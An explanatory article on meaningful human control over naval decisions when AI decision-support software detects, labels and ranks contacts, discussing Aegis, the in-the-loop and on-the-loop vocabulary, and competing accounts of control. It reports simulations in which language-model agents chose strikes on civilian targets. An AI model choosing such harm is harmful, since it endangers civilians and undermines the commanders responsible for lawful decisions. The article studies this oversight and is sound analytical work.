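# Human control of naval decisions when AI prepares the information

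## What does a naval commander decide, and what does AI do first?

Human control of naval decisions is the ability of commanders, on a ship or in a headquarters ashore, to decide how their forces respond to the vessels, aircraft and missiles around them. Commanders have almost always based these decisions on a picture put together by other people, and for some decades also by computers, rather than on raw observation. Navies are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) software to this process. It detects objects, labels them, ranks them by threat and sometimes recommends what to do.

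A decision-support system is software that gathers, interprets or ranks information, or recommends an action, and leaves the decision to a person. It produces pre-analysed input, which is information that software has selected, combined, labelled or scored before the decision-maker sees it. A commander who receives this input keeps the formal power to decide, but what diplomats and ethicists call meaningful human control also requires information and time. Whether she has that control depends a good deal on how many steps the software has taken before she looks at the screen.

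### One contact, from radar to order

Those steps belong to a decision chain, the sequence of people and systems from sensor to order. The chain also includes the people who designed, tested and configured the software, most of whom never go to sea. On a warship, most of the chain runs through one room, which the US Navy calls the Combat Information Center and other navies call the operations room. In a March 1945 letter reproduced by the Navy Department Library, the commander of the US Fleet defined it as a space with radar, plotting and communications equipment, where a trained crew keeps the captain informed of the "location, identity, and movement" of friendly and enemy forces.

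The U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training*, a set of undated lesson notes for junior officers, gives a fuller account of who does what. The notes are old enough to mention F-14 fighters, and the posts vary with the type of ship and its state of readiness. But the order of work they describe is probably still a fair guide.

When an unknown vessel appears on a surface-search radar, the radar operator detects the echo, reports it and gives it a designation such as "Skunk A". A watch officer or supervisor confirms the designation before anyone passes it on. An operator at a console then enters the contact in the combat system. This creates a track, which is a record of the object's position, movement and assigned identity. A tracking supervisor is responsible for the accuracy of these records. Ships in a group also exchange tracks by data link, so some of the symbols on a captain's display come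 from other ships' sensors.

The next step is identification. An identification operator works on the track, the electronic warfare supervisor tries to match any radar signals the vessel gives off, and lookouts report what they can see. In a larger group, a surveillance coordinator pulls together the identification of all surface contacts in the area. For aircraft, the crew can also use IFF (identification, friend or foe), an electronic challenge that a friendly transponder answers with a code. According to the air warfare lesson in the U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training*, an aircraft that doesn't reply may be neutral, hostile, or friendly with a broken transponder. A mistake in identification can go uncorrected through to the commander's order, as it did in 1988 when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655.

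Besides establishing a vessel's identity, somebody has to infer its intent, meaning what its captain plans to do. No sensor measures intent, so the inference draws on course, speed, emissions, intelligence reports and whatever else is happening that day. On an American ship, the main evaluation falls to the tactical action officer, who represents the captain in the use of weapons and the defence of the ship. Possible responses range from watching a little longer, to making a radio call or changing course, to opening fire. The captain chooses among them or delegates the choice. Captains designate their tactical action officers in writing and, according to the notes, usually authorize them to release weapons. The order then goes to the bridge if the ship is to turn, or through a weapons coordinator to the gun and missile crews.

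The fleet's headquarters ashore follows the same chain more slowly and over a much larger area. In the US Navy this is the Maritime Operations Center, where staff combine information from many ships and other sources for the fleet commander. The headquarters decides which contacts matter to the fleet, where ships should go and which plan to follow. A ship's captain may therefore receive an order, or a warning about a particular vessel, based on analysis she took no part in.

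Pre-analysis at sea is at least eighty years old. The lesson notes define the "processing" of information in the operations room as, among other things, "elimination of all non-essential data", and for most of that time sailors decided what was non-essential. A captain who doubted them could ask, and the electronic warfare supervisor, for example, could answer that the signal was faint or that it matched two kinds of radar. Automating the filtering changes whom the captain can ask.

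### Four stages at which software can do the work

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave engineers a way to describe where automation sits in a chain like this. It splits the work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, and lets designers automate each stage to a different degree. An older scale by Sheridan and Verplank, which is still popular, ranks automation on a single line of ten levels, with the person doing less at each higher level. How much to automate each stage matters because, in the 2000 paper's words, automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

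Applied to the unknown vessel, the model looks roughly like this.

| Step in the chain | Stage | What software can do before a person looks |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Acquiring information | Separate real echoes from sea clutter |
| Track | Acquiring and analysing | Join reports from several sensors into one record |
| Identification | Analysing | Suggest or assign an identity |
| Assessment of intent | Analysing | Compare movements with known patterns and score the threat |
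| Choice of response | Selecting a decision | Rank the options or recommend one |
| Order | Carrying it out | Steer, aim or launch |

Pre-analysis belongs to the first two stages, but the best-known terms for human control describe the last two. A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person approves, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless a supervising person stops it. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper by a US Navy commander, uses both terms and adds a third, the human out of the loop, for a machine that performs the whole task without intervention.

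Two destroyers could both have a "human in the loop" even if sailors detect, label and assess every contact on one and software does all of that on the other, as long as the captain approves each response. The second captain, however, would know the outside world almost entirely through the software. The phrase becomes even less clear when software also recommends a response, because software then enters the third stage while a person still gives the approval.

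### Advisers and weapons

The loop vocabulary has this gap partly because people developed it for weapons. The 2012 US directive on autonomy in weapons, as quoted by Montgomery, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected. The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, and Scharre (2023), who led the working group behind the original, has annotated the new text. Even for weapons, the US does not require a human in the loop, according to Horowitz (2025), who complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials and world leaders often cite such a requirement.

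A decision-support system falls outside both definitions because it neither selects targets in the directive's sense nor launches anything; a person does both after reading its output. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, objects to drawing the boundary at the weapon. It argues that the lethal decision really happens in the software layer above the weapon, which then escapes the rules on assurance and accountability. The claim about where the decision happens goes too far for systems that advise, because a captain who has good grounds and enough time to refuse a recommendation still makes the decision herself. But the concern about the boundary is fair, since a tool that only labels ships can influence the use of force without meeting the definition of a weapon.

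### Aegis, or rules written in advance

The most important system already at sea is Aegis, which is carried by American destroyers and cruisers and by ships of several allies, including Japan, Spain and Australia. *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), an official U.S. Navy fact file, says it was designed to cover everything "from detection to kill". Its radar can search, track more than 100 targets and guide missiles at the same time. *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training manual, calls Aegis the service's first system capable of reacting fully automatically to intense air attack.

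Aegis does this with if-then rules known as doctrine statements. Each one describes a class of tracks and tells the system what to do with them. Montgomery lists the properties a rule can use:

- geometry, such as range, bearing and altitude
- motion, such as speed, course and whether the object is closing
- identity and the reply to an IFF challenge
- category (air, surface or subsurface)

In an invented example, a statement might tell the system to treat an air track as a threat if it is within a certain range, closing fast, flying low and giving no friendly reply. Before a deployment, the crew gets the characteristics of the threats it is likely to meet in the region and writes general and threat-specific statements to match. A sailor at a console may therefore make part of a firing decision weeks before the object appears. The crew should rewrite the statements when the ship moves to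 another region.

When an echo arrives, the system classifies it by these properties. If the result points to a hostile missile, the system works out a fire-control solution (the calculation that lets a weapon hit a moving target), selects a weapon and, if the crew has set it to, launches with no further human action. The crew is then on the loop. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from an advocacy group, groups Aegis with the Phalanx gun, which defends ships at close range, and the Army's Patriot missile system as systems that can engage targets under defined conditions without a person firing each shot.

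The US Navy does not normally run Aegis like that. Montgomery describes a deliberate human break before engagement, which crews write into the doctrine statements and back up with a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch that disables the missile launchers. With the break in place, the crew is in the loop because the system cannot fire until a person acts. The crew can therefore adjust how automatically Aegis engages, depending on the mission and the kind of threat.

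Montgomery's interviews with Aegis operators found two reasons for the break. The first was a norm of command that a human, properly the captain, should make any decision to use lethal force. The second was distrust, because operators did not fully understand how the doctrine statements interacted and knew that weather and coastal clutter can make a radar report objects that are not there or miss real ones. The interviews cannot show how widespread this distrust is, but its causes are specific enough to be believable. Montgomery does not think the break is a good response to these concerns, because a crew that must approve each shot against supersonic missiles may lose the ship while it deliberates.

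The switch gives an officer control over only the last stage. Before the officer turns the key, the radar has already separated objects from other signals, and those objects have been sorted by rule.

### Rules, learned models and text

Software of Aegis's generation follows rules that people wrote. *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2*, a 2024 paper by Tate and Cooke, scientists at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes rule-based algorithms as explicit instructions, usually from engineers and experts in the field, that produce the same behaviour in the same situation and do not learn. When such a system gets a track wrong, somebody can in principle find the rule responsible, but this may take longer than a watch lasts, as the confusion among Montgomery's operators suggests.

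In machine learning, by contrast, developers supply examples or a reward signal, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs fit. No one writes the rule that turns a zigzag course into a threat score, so an officer has no rule to look up. Warships pose a particular difficulty because, as Tate and Cooke observe, they work in a wide range of environments, seldom repeat the same task and rarely meet a serious threat. Developers therefore have few real examples of the events for which a commander would most want a reliable rating. Simulation can supply more, but the model then learns from what the simulation's designers imagined.

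Language models, which learn from large bodies of text and produce text, suit a different part of the chain, where they can condense reports and logs or draft an account of the situation for someone with no time to read the originals. In *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, a July 2026 essay written from the standpoint of a ship's executive officer (XO), or second-in-command, Babick asks for tools that would turn two hundred pages of logs into a brief. Babick also wants these tools to show the source material behind their conclusions, because otherwise the officer cannot tell whether the summary has left out something that mattered. A summary is pre-analysed input, as a threat label is, but it is easier to mistake for plain information.

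### What navies are trying out and what they plan

Aegis is in service. Most of the newer work is at an earlier point, and official announcements do not always make the difference plain.

In April 2026 Vice Admiral Mike Vernazza, who commands Naval Information Forces, told a conference that the US Navy was moving to put AI into its Maritime Operations Centers. Taylor (2026), in *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers, admiral says*, quotes him on the Navy's plan to create a "human-machine team" that can "anticipate adversary actions and recommend optimal courses of action". Anticipating an adversary's actions is part of the second stage, analysis, and recommending a course of action is the third stage. A Navy summary sheet also lists "decision advantage for Maritime Operations Centers" among the innovations the Navy hopes will offset its adversaries' strengths.

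The plan is consistent with the Navy leadership's position. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations, presented the Navy's new Fighting Instructions on 9 February 2026, according to the U.S. Naval War College's *Chief of Naval Operations Announces Navy’s “Fighting Instructions”* (2026). The document criticises the Navy for having treated AI as "experimental rather than foundational" and calls for the service to embed it in core naval functions and for commanders to be able to deploy it reliably during operations. FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026), a trade-press report on a conference the next day, describes a Navy that was still piloting AI tools for decision support, tracking activity at sea, managing the networks that connect sensors to weapons, and forecasting maintenance. Caudle said he was "not satisfied with where we are in the AI journey".

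In July the Department of the Navy followed with a strategy for data and AI. The acting secretary, Hung Cao, describes it in the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) as a roadmap to an "AI-first" fleet with "faster, better decisions". The strategy would also push decisions about risk down to the lowest level of the organisation. That may speed up adoption, but it also means that more junior people will judge whether a tool is safe to rely on.

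Britain's Intelligent Ship project is the best-documented attempt to study how such tools work in an operations room, though it was confined to the laboratory. Tate and Cooke describe three phases. In the first, Dstl paid companies to develop AI agents, programs that each handled one function such as navigation, power or damage control, and built a software test bed to connect them. In the second, military advisers acted as operators in a simulated naval scenario while researchers assessed the advisers' trust in the system and awareness of the situation. In the third, which concentrated on air defence, researchers designed the human roles and the software together.

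The trials raised the problem that several agents may recommend conflicting actions, because the best heading for a weapon may be a poor one for avoiding a collision. The project therefore used an arbitrator, software that resolves conflicts between recommendations and can rank them for the operator. One version, CIAO, used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward and penalty. Tate and Cooke want arbitration to be explainable, and it needs to be, because a commander who sees only the winning recommendation loses a useful sign that the case was doubtful. Operators' trust and awareness also suffered when the display did not show whether an agent had no recommendation or was still calculating.

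Tate and Cooke acknowledge that the experiments did not use realistic data, so they reveal little about how noisy or missing sensor readings would affect the software or the people relying on it. Conditions at sea are harsh in this respect. Babick describes destroyers whose combat systems combine sensors that refresh at different rates and fail in different ways, whose satellite links drop without warning, and whose watchstanders may work six hours on and six off for weeks.

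### Ninety seconds

In an invented case adapted from a 2026 essay, a destroyer is patrolling the Indo-Pacific. Its software has combined several sensors' reports on an unidentified ship into a single track, rates the ship's movements 94% likely to be hostile, and recommends that the destroyer take up an intercept position. The commander has ninety seconds to decide before the chance to take that position passes.

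Aegis's doctrine statements sort tracks by written conditions and, unlike the tool in the example, do not estimate anyone's intentions. The tool is closer to what Vernazza promised for the headquarters ashore, but it is aboard a ship. The commander is in the loop in the strict sense, because the destroyer will not turn until she orders it. The software is not a weapon and an intercept is only a movement, but the other captain will see a warship turning towards him and draw his own conclusions.

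The commander's display shows a symbol with another ship's course and speed, the label "hostile", a confidence score of 94, the recommended position and the time remaining. She cannot tell which sensors contributed to the label, whether one of them had dropped out, or what the software discarded as clutter. Nor can she tell what "hostile" meant in the model's training examples, who labelled them, or how many resembled this ship in these waters. The system assigns the confidence score to its own output, and the display doesn't show how often ships with that score turned out to be hostile.

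The commander also isn't shown other explanations for the vessel's movements, such as a fishing boat recovering its gear or a merchant ship avoiding a shoal. If the software evaluated a radio call, or a slower approach that would have left her ten minutes to decide, it ranked those options lower and she never saw them. She can ask her tactical action officer for a second opinion, but he is looking at the same track.

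## What makes human control meaningful?

Few people would say that the destroyer's commander controls the decision just because she can reject the recommended intercept. Diplomats, lawyers and philosophers have argued since 2013 about what else someone in her position needs, although for most of that time they focused on autonomous weapons rather than software that gives advice.

### A phrase made for weapons

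The phrase "meaningful human control" entered diplomacy through papers published in 2013 by Article 36, a small British organisation that campaigns on the harm weapons cause, as governments prepared to discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations. Article 36 wanted a person to take a positive action to start each attack and to answer for the result. It also wanted that person to know enough about the target area and about why a system had suggested a particular object as a target. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) credits the organisation with the distinction between meaningful and merely perfunctory control.

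Heather Roff and Richard Moyes started from two premises in a 2016 briefing paper for a UN meeting of experts. The first is that a machine applying force with no human control at all is unacceptable. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, doesn't have control in any substantial sense. They were writing about weapons, but the second premise also fairly describes bad decision support.

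States adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" without settling what it meant. In 2018 the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons asked for it to be "further elaborated and clarified", in a passage quoted by *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021). The group has since moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026). The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

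### What the main accounts require

Horowitz and Scharre offered an early definition in a 2015 primer. They looked at how armed forces control the weapons they already have, reasoning that a standard which many ordinary weapons would fail was probably too strict. They arrived at three components:

- The people who use the weapon make informed, conscious decisions about its use.
- They have enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
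- Developers have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed force has trained its operators, so that people can control its use effectively.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a more abstract account in 2018. They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action when it comes from a decision process that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied this to whole arrangements of people, machines and procedures, and set two conditions. The tracking condition requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. The tracing condition requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person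 must understand what the system can do, what its use may cause, and that others may rightly hold them responsible.

Neither condition requires direct manual control. Suppose the unidentified ship is a fishing boat hauling in its gear, which is a good reason not to intercept it. Tracking holds only if some part of the arrangement, such as the software, the commander or a lookout, would notice this and change what the destroyer does. Tracing can fail when one person understands the system's weaknesses and another accepts responsibility for using it. An engineer at the contractor may know that the model does badly with fishing boats but not that this destroyer is relying on it today, while the commander accepts responsibility without having heard of the weakness.

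In 2021 Amoroso and Tamburrini described three roles for the person in control. The person acts as a fail-safe, stopping a malfunction or a misclassification from ending in an unlawful attack. The person is also an "accountability attractor", someone on whom legal responsibility can properly fall. Finally, the person is a moral agent, ensuring that decisions about human lives come from a being capable of moral judgement.

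Albrecht, Braun and colleagues argue in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain* that a signature does not secure accountability when the signatory has checked nothing. They compare such an operator to a person who presses a button every time a light comes on. If the light stands for a grave decision by an AI system, pressing the button does not improve the decision or make the person meaningfully responsible for the harm, although it does give the organisation somebody to blame.

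### From weapons to advice

These accounts grew out of a debate about machines that act, whereas a decision-support system only gives advice. Albrecht and colleagues argue that meaningful control needs a person who is significantly involved in the decision and expert enough to evaluate it. Meeting these requirements brings back the human whom a highly autonomous system was meant to replace, and at sea or under water the communication link may be too slow or unreliable for that human to intervene anyway. Albrecht and colleagues conclude that people should use decision support or human-AI teams where responsibility matters most, because the human is then in charge of the decision from the beginning.

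Amoroso and colleagues think that advice has a control problem of its own. They take a requirement that the International Committee of the Red Cross set for autonomous weapons in 2021: people must be able to assess whether the weapon's design or situation confines it to legitimate military targets, and to intervene as required. Since advisory software applies no force, the main danger lies in what it leads people to believe. Amoroso and colleagues therefore write a parallel requirement, which they call extended meaningful human control. It asks for people who can do four things:

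1. assess whether the system's inferences about the world are true
2. form considered and well-informed judgements about its recommendations
3. evaluate the likely real effects of acting on them
4. filter the system's information and advice

On the destroyer, the commander needs the first ability to check the track and its label, by asking whether there is one ship where the symbol shows one and whether its movements suggest an attack. She needs the second to judge the intercept, which may be a poor idea even if the label is right. The third requires her to predict what the other captain will do when a warship turns towards him. The fourth would let her keep the ship's position and speed, which she may have good reason to believe, and set aside the judgement that it is hostile.

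Amoroso and colleagues argue that a fail-safe is needed even when a human takes the final decision, because time pressure, too much information and incentives from superiors can prevent that human from verifying or dissenting, which leaves a "procedural façade of control". Bode (2026), a professor at the University of Southern Denmark, made the same point to a UN meeting in Geneva in June. She used the term nominal control for cases where people appear to perform legal, safety and ethical functions but lack the time, information or cognitive capacity to do so, and she gave decision support as perhaps the best illustration. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from a policy institute, likewise warns that such tools can contribute to misidentified targets and unintended escalation "even where a human remains formally in control".

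Amoroso and colleagues have the stronger argument in this dispute. Even Albrecht and colleagues describe rubber-stamping, in which a person accepts a machine's decision without being able to assess it, and they attribute it to missing expertise and time pressure. Labelling the software's output a recommendation removes neither cause. A person can be formally in charge from the beginning and still be unable to find out what they need to assess that output.

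Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, distinguishes tools that improve awareness of the battlefield from tools that reshape the decision by suggesting courses of action. The distinction helps in deciding how closely to examine a tool, but the extended requirement rightly applies to both kinds, because the label "hostile" makes some responses look reckless and others prudent before the software has recommended anything.

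### Six conditions, and how the destroyer fares

Words such as "well-informed" don't tell an inspector what to look for on a ship. The accounts overlap enough, however, to yield conditions that someone could test. Drawing on papers by Ekelhof and Eklund, Hepworth and colleagues list four elements that recur in definitions of meaningful human control:

- trained and experienced operators who receive clear and reliable information
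- a means of intervening, with enough time to understand the situation first
- a well-tested system that behaves predictably
- an accountability framework that runs from design to decommissioning

For decision support, the first element is best split into evidence and competence, and the second into time and authority. The third becomes part of competence, because a commander cannot make the software reliable but does need to know how reliable it is. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* describes this as a requirement that operators know a system is reliable and appropriate to the context. The person must also have another option if she rejects the software's advice, a condition the list leaves out.

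| Condition | A test someone could run |
|---|---|
| Access to evidence | Can the commander reach information that could show the output to be wrong? |
| Time | Can a trained officer finish the relevant checks before the deadline? |
| Competence | Can she say where this tool tends to fail, and do its test records agree? |
| Real alternatives | Does she know of another workable response besides the recommended one? |
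| Authority to refuse | Can she refuse without asking permission or paying a penalty for it? |
| Traceable responsibility | Can an investigator name the people who chose the data, settings and place of use? |

The destroyer's commander doesn't have access to the evidence. She needs a way to check facts that could count against the label, though she doesn't need to see the raw radar returns. If a sensor dropped out ten minutes ago, the ship's systems may well have recorded it, but somewhere she can't check within ninety seconds.

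Whether ninety seconds is enough depends on what the crew needs to check. In that time, a practised crew could ask a lookout what he sees and the electronic warfare supervisor what the ship is emitting, but nobody could find out how the model reached its score. Operators in other settings have had as little as ten seconds, according to Bode in the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*. The source of the deadline also matters. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish the inherent time scarcity that a threat imposes from the induced scarcity that an organisation creates by making people keep pace with software.

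A senior officer's competence is easy to overestimate. After twenty years at sea, she knows how warships and fishing boats behave, but she hasn't learned from that experience where a particular version of an AI model tends to fail. She would have to learn that from the people who tested the model, and they may never have written down their findings in a form that reached her ship.

A commander can lose sight of alternatives that nobody has forbidden. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, published by the Canadian peace research organisation Project Ploughshares, warns that decision-support tools can narrow the options people perceive. If the commander rejects the software's recommendation for dealing with a possibly hostile ship, she has no other worked-out plan, so refusing looks like doing nothing. A display that included the options the software ranked lower would give her other plans to choose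 from.

Her authority to refuse is the only condition that clearly holds, at least on paper, and it may be weaker in practice. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an officer who overrides the system and turns out to be wrong will take the blame personally, while one who follows a bad recommendation can blame the AI. Finding out what happened to the last few officers who refused a recommendation would test for this.

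The log will show the officer's order, so responsibility will be traceable to her. It may not show who set the score at which the software displays "hostile", who labelled the training examples, or who accepted the tool for use in this region. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a campaign's statement to the UN experts, reports that the text under negotiation in March recognised that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. The principle is sound, but it doesn't establish which person should be held responsible.

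So the commander can still give the order, and the helmsman still obey it, when five of the conditions fail completely and the sixth fails partly. In the example, her control is nominal or close to it, because evidence and alternatives are missing and competence is doubtful. She might have enough time for a quick check if she had the means to make one.

How much that matters depends on the action that follows. She can break off an intercept after a few minutes, provided the other captain hasn't reacted badly, so a navy could reasonably accept a less thorough check for it than for a missile launch. It would be wrong, though, to average the six conditions into a single score, because meeting one does not make up for failing another. Plenty of time, for example, does not help an officer who has no evidence to examine.

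### Where in the chain does control sit?

The commander comes last in a long chain, and other people could have supplied most of the conditions she lacks. Several writers therefore doubt that the moment of approval is the right place to look for meaningful control. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that what matters is how far humans control the process, whatever their position in the loop. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) calls final human approval an answer "as obvious as it is wrong", because by then algorithms may have positioned forces and ranked the targets.

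Merel Ekelhof developed the alternative in a 2019 article based on how air forces plan strikes. A commander sets the aims, analysts propose and vet targets, planners choose weapons and estimate the harm to civilians, lawyers advise, and a pilot carries out the attack. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the building below. Human control seems almost absent if one looks only at the cockpit, even though no AI is involved. Ekelhof argues that control is distributed among many people, who exercise parts of it over days or weeks.

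Bode extends the question of human control to the whole life of a system, from design to use. In *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues object to relying on the final stage of targeting alone for human agency. In Geneva, Bode proposed two practices from *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a toolkit by Nadibaidze and Bode (2026). The first is a set of channels through which users can question a system's outputs, compare them with other sources and report problems to its developers. The second is consistent documentation, so that knowledge of a weakness passes along the chain of command. For the destroyer, this would mean that the engineer's doubts about fishing boats reach the operations room before the ship sails.

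People earlier in the process make decisions that shape what a commander later does, sometimes without realizing it. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in which language models chose the warring nations' actions. LLaMA-3.1 selected an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 selected an average of 0.90. These were general-purpose models that newer ones have since replaced, and they acted as agents rather than advisers, so the figures are weak evidence about any tool on a ship. But Drinkall seems right to infer that the people who pick the model for a planning tool are also picking a level of legal and moral risk, even if they probably see the choice as procurement.

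Good control earlier in the process can sometimes make up for having none at the end. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* gives the example of an expert archer, who sets up the shot, feels the wind change and releases the arrow during a lull. The archer can't call the arrow back, but the shot was still under control. Aegis crews do something similar when they write doctrine statements for the missiles they expect to meet in a region. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) calls this control by design. It separates this from direct control, the power to stop an engagement, which it treats as mainly an emergency measure. If people foresaw this kind of threat, the doctrine statement fits it and a few seconds' delay could lose the ship, then most of the useful judgement has to come beforehand.

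The archer's case depends on the wind not changing much while the arrow is in the air. The unidentified ship is different because the facts that should decide the matter arise after the designers, testers and procurement staff have finished their work. They could establish how often the tool is right about ships of a certain kind, but not that this ship would have its nets out or that an ally would announce an exercise in the area that morning. If nobody can take in such facts at the time of the decision, the arrangement fails the tracking condition, however carefully people built it.

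Distributing control among several people carries a second risk. Ekelhof's pilot can reasonably rely on the target file because analysts examined the evidence and somebody vetted their work. If the analysts begin to accept a model's nominations, and the vetters check only that the file is complete, each person in the chain relies on a judgement that nobody has made. *Losing the Loop*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, describes a general pattern in which human judgement shifts into design and policy as autonomy increases, and deliberation at the point of action is lost.

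Upstream control is therefore necessary for a commander who uses these tools, since she can't test a model herself and her competence depends on the people who did. It can substitute for her own control only in narrow classes of events that people can describe in advance. An encounter with an unknown ship whose intentions are uncertain is almost the opposite, and it is the kind of case in which a navy gives a commander advice and leaves the decision to her.

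### Is the term too vague?

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* reports that people often consider the phrase "meaningful human control" vague, impractical and misunderstood. Albrecht and colleagues add that its users often don't say what the control is for, such as safety or responsibility. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, prefers "mindful human control", which emphasizes the mind of the person deciding.

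The complaint that "meaningful control" is vague is justified when the phrase is used alone. Two governments can both promise it when one means a trained officer with a second source of evidence and the other means a person with a button. The complaint is less convincing against the detailed accounts of meaningful control, which differ more in emphasis than in content. Nearly all of them include information, the ability to intervene and accountability. Some vagueness is also unavoidable, because the time and number of sources needed will differ between a radio call and a missile. Law and seamanship already use open standards, such as the duty to keep a proper lookout, and work out what they require through practice and the examination of accidents. A navy that adopts the phrase also needs to adopt the tests that define it.

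### Would "command" be a better word?

Hepworth and colleagues argue that "control" is the wrong relationship to have with machines. They cite Australian doctrine, which describes command as responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership, and control as a narrower authority over how subordinates carry out orders. Many Western forces practise mission command, in which the commander states the purpose and the limits and trusts subordinates to work out the rest. Hepworth and colleagues want to treat capable machines the same way. They argue that constant supervision gives up the speed that makes the machine useful and relies on communication links that an enemy will try to cut.

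They illustrate "meaningful human command" with an invented story. A commander has to evacuate a badly wounded soldier under fire and gives the job to an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander picks the second, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and orders it to report back if a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance, but its message doesn't go through, so it takes the detour on its own because this fits the commander's overall intent. The vehicle is already on its way when the notification reaches the commander, who approves the detour.

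The idea has attractions for navies, which have sent captains over the horizon with general orders for centuries. An earlier version appears in *Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023), which proposed that commanders write directives before deployment setting out what an autonomous system may do in given situations. These directives are similar to the doctrine statements navies already use in Aegis. Hepworth and colleagues trace the inspiration for them to the advance directives patients write about their medical care.

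But mission command rests on mutual trust, and Hepworth and colleagues accept that this principle does not apply to machines. A commander can have confidence in a vehicle's performance, but the vehicle can't trust her or share her experience. Hepworth and colleagues also class shared understanding and the commander's intent as only partly applicable. More importantly for decision support, their vehicle is a subordinate that carries out an order, whereas the destroyer's software supplies the picture the commander bases her order on. If that picture contains a false label and she forms her intent on it, stating the intent clearly is not much use.

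In the story, before the vehicle moves, the commander chooses among three routes that it generated, using its estimates of exposure, duration and mechanical risk. If those estimates were wrong, or if the vehicle had left out a better route, the commander would have fully exercised command but had only nominal control over the choice. So the concept of command can describe the relationship with a machine that acts, but it assumes that someone has already met the conditions for control over the information. The habit of setting limits in advance does carry over to software that prepares information. A captain could instruct her software to alert her whenever a sensor drops out, or whenever a second explanation of a ship's movements scores nearly as high as the first.

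### What if the machine is more accurate?

The hardest objection is that it may not matter if human control is only nominal. If software identifies ships better than officers do, a commander who can really overrule it may only add mistakes. Albrecht and colleagues accept a version of this objection for fields without special ethical demands. They find it hard to say what ethical barrier would remain once a highly autonomous vehicle is demonstrably safe enough. Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, challenges the claim that even high-stakes military systems must be under meaningful human control.

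A human check can reduce errors or add to them, as an invented example shows. Suppose a tool wrongly identifies 60 ships in every 1,000. A commander catches half of these errors but also overrules 5% of the 940 correct identifications. She removes 30 errors and adds 47, so the total rises from 60 to 77. If she wrongly overrules only 2%, she adds about 19 and the total falls to 49. With this tool and this rate of catching errors, her check increases the total once she overrules a little more than 3% of correct identifications. A navy that wants a human check should therefore measure both how often commanders catch the tool's errors and how often they overrule its correct identifications.

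*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses information theory to measure a person's share in an outcome. The share is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the automation's part is known, divided by the initial uncertainty. In symbols, this is H(Z|Y)/H(Z), where Z is the outcome, Y is the automation's part and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a tool recommends an intercept in half of all cases, and a commander follows its advice 98% of the time whether or not it recommends one, her share is about 14%. The paper finds that the human share is often low even when people keep major functions, and concludes that policies of keeping a human in the loop can mislead. However, a commander who examines every case and agrees with a good tool gets the same score as one who never looks. The measure reflects how much difference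 she usually makes, which limits its use for judging her as a fail-safe, since a fail-safe is supposed to change the outcome only rarely.

Accuracy is also an average over past cases. Amoroso and colleagues stress that a system with excellent test results can still make rare, unpredictable errors, and that studies of deliberately manipulated inputs have found mistakes a human would easily avoid. A warship's opponents have good reason to look for such inputs. A person who is less accurate than the system overall may still catch some of the failures an enemy has engineered, if she has evidence the enemy hasn't manipulated.

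In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) point out that a targeting system may correctly identify enemy combatants whom the law permits soldiers to attack and still miss reasons not to attack them. No developer can train a system on every factor that might bear on such a decision. At sea, an unidentified ship may really be hostile, and intercepting it may still be a mistake because talks are under way or because its captain is looking for a pretext. A higher score for the label "hostile" doesn't help a commander decide whether to intercept the ship in those circumstances. Boardman and Butcher (2019) distinguish meaningful control from operationally effective control. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) builds on this distinction and warns that attention to performance alone may erode meaningful control.

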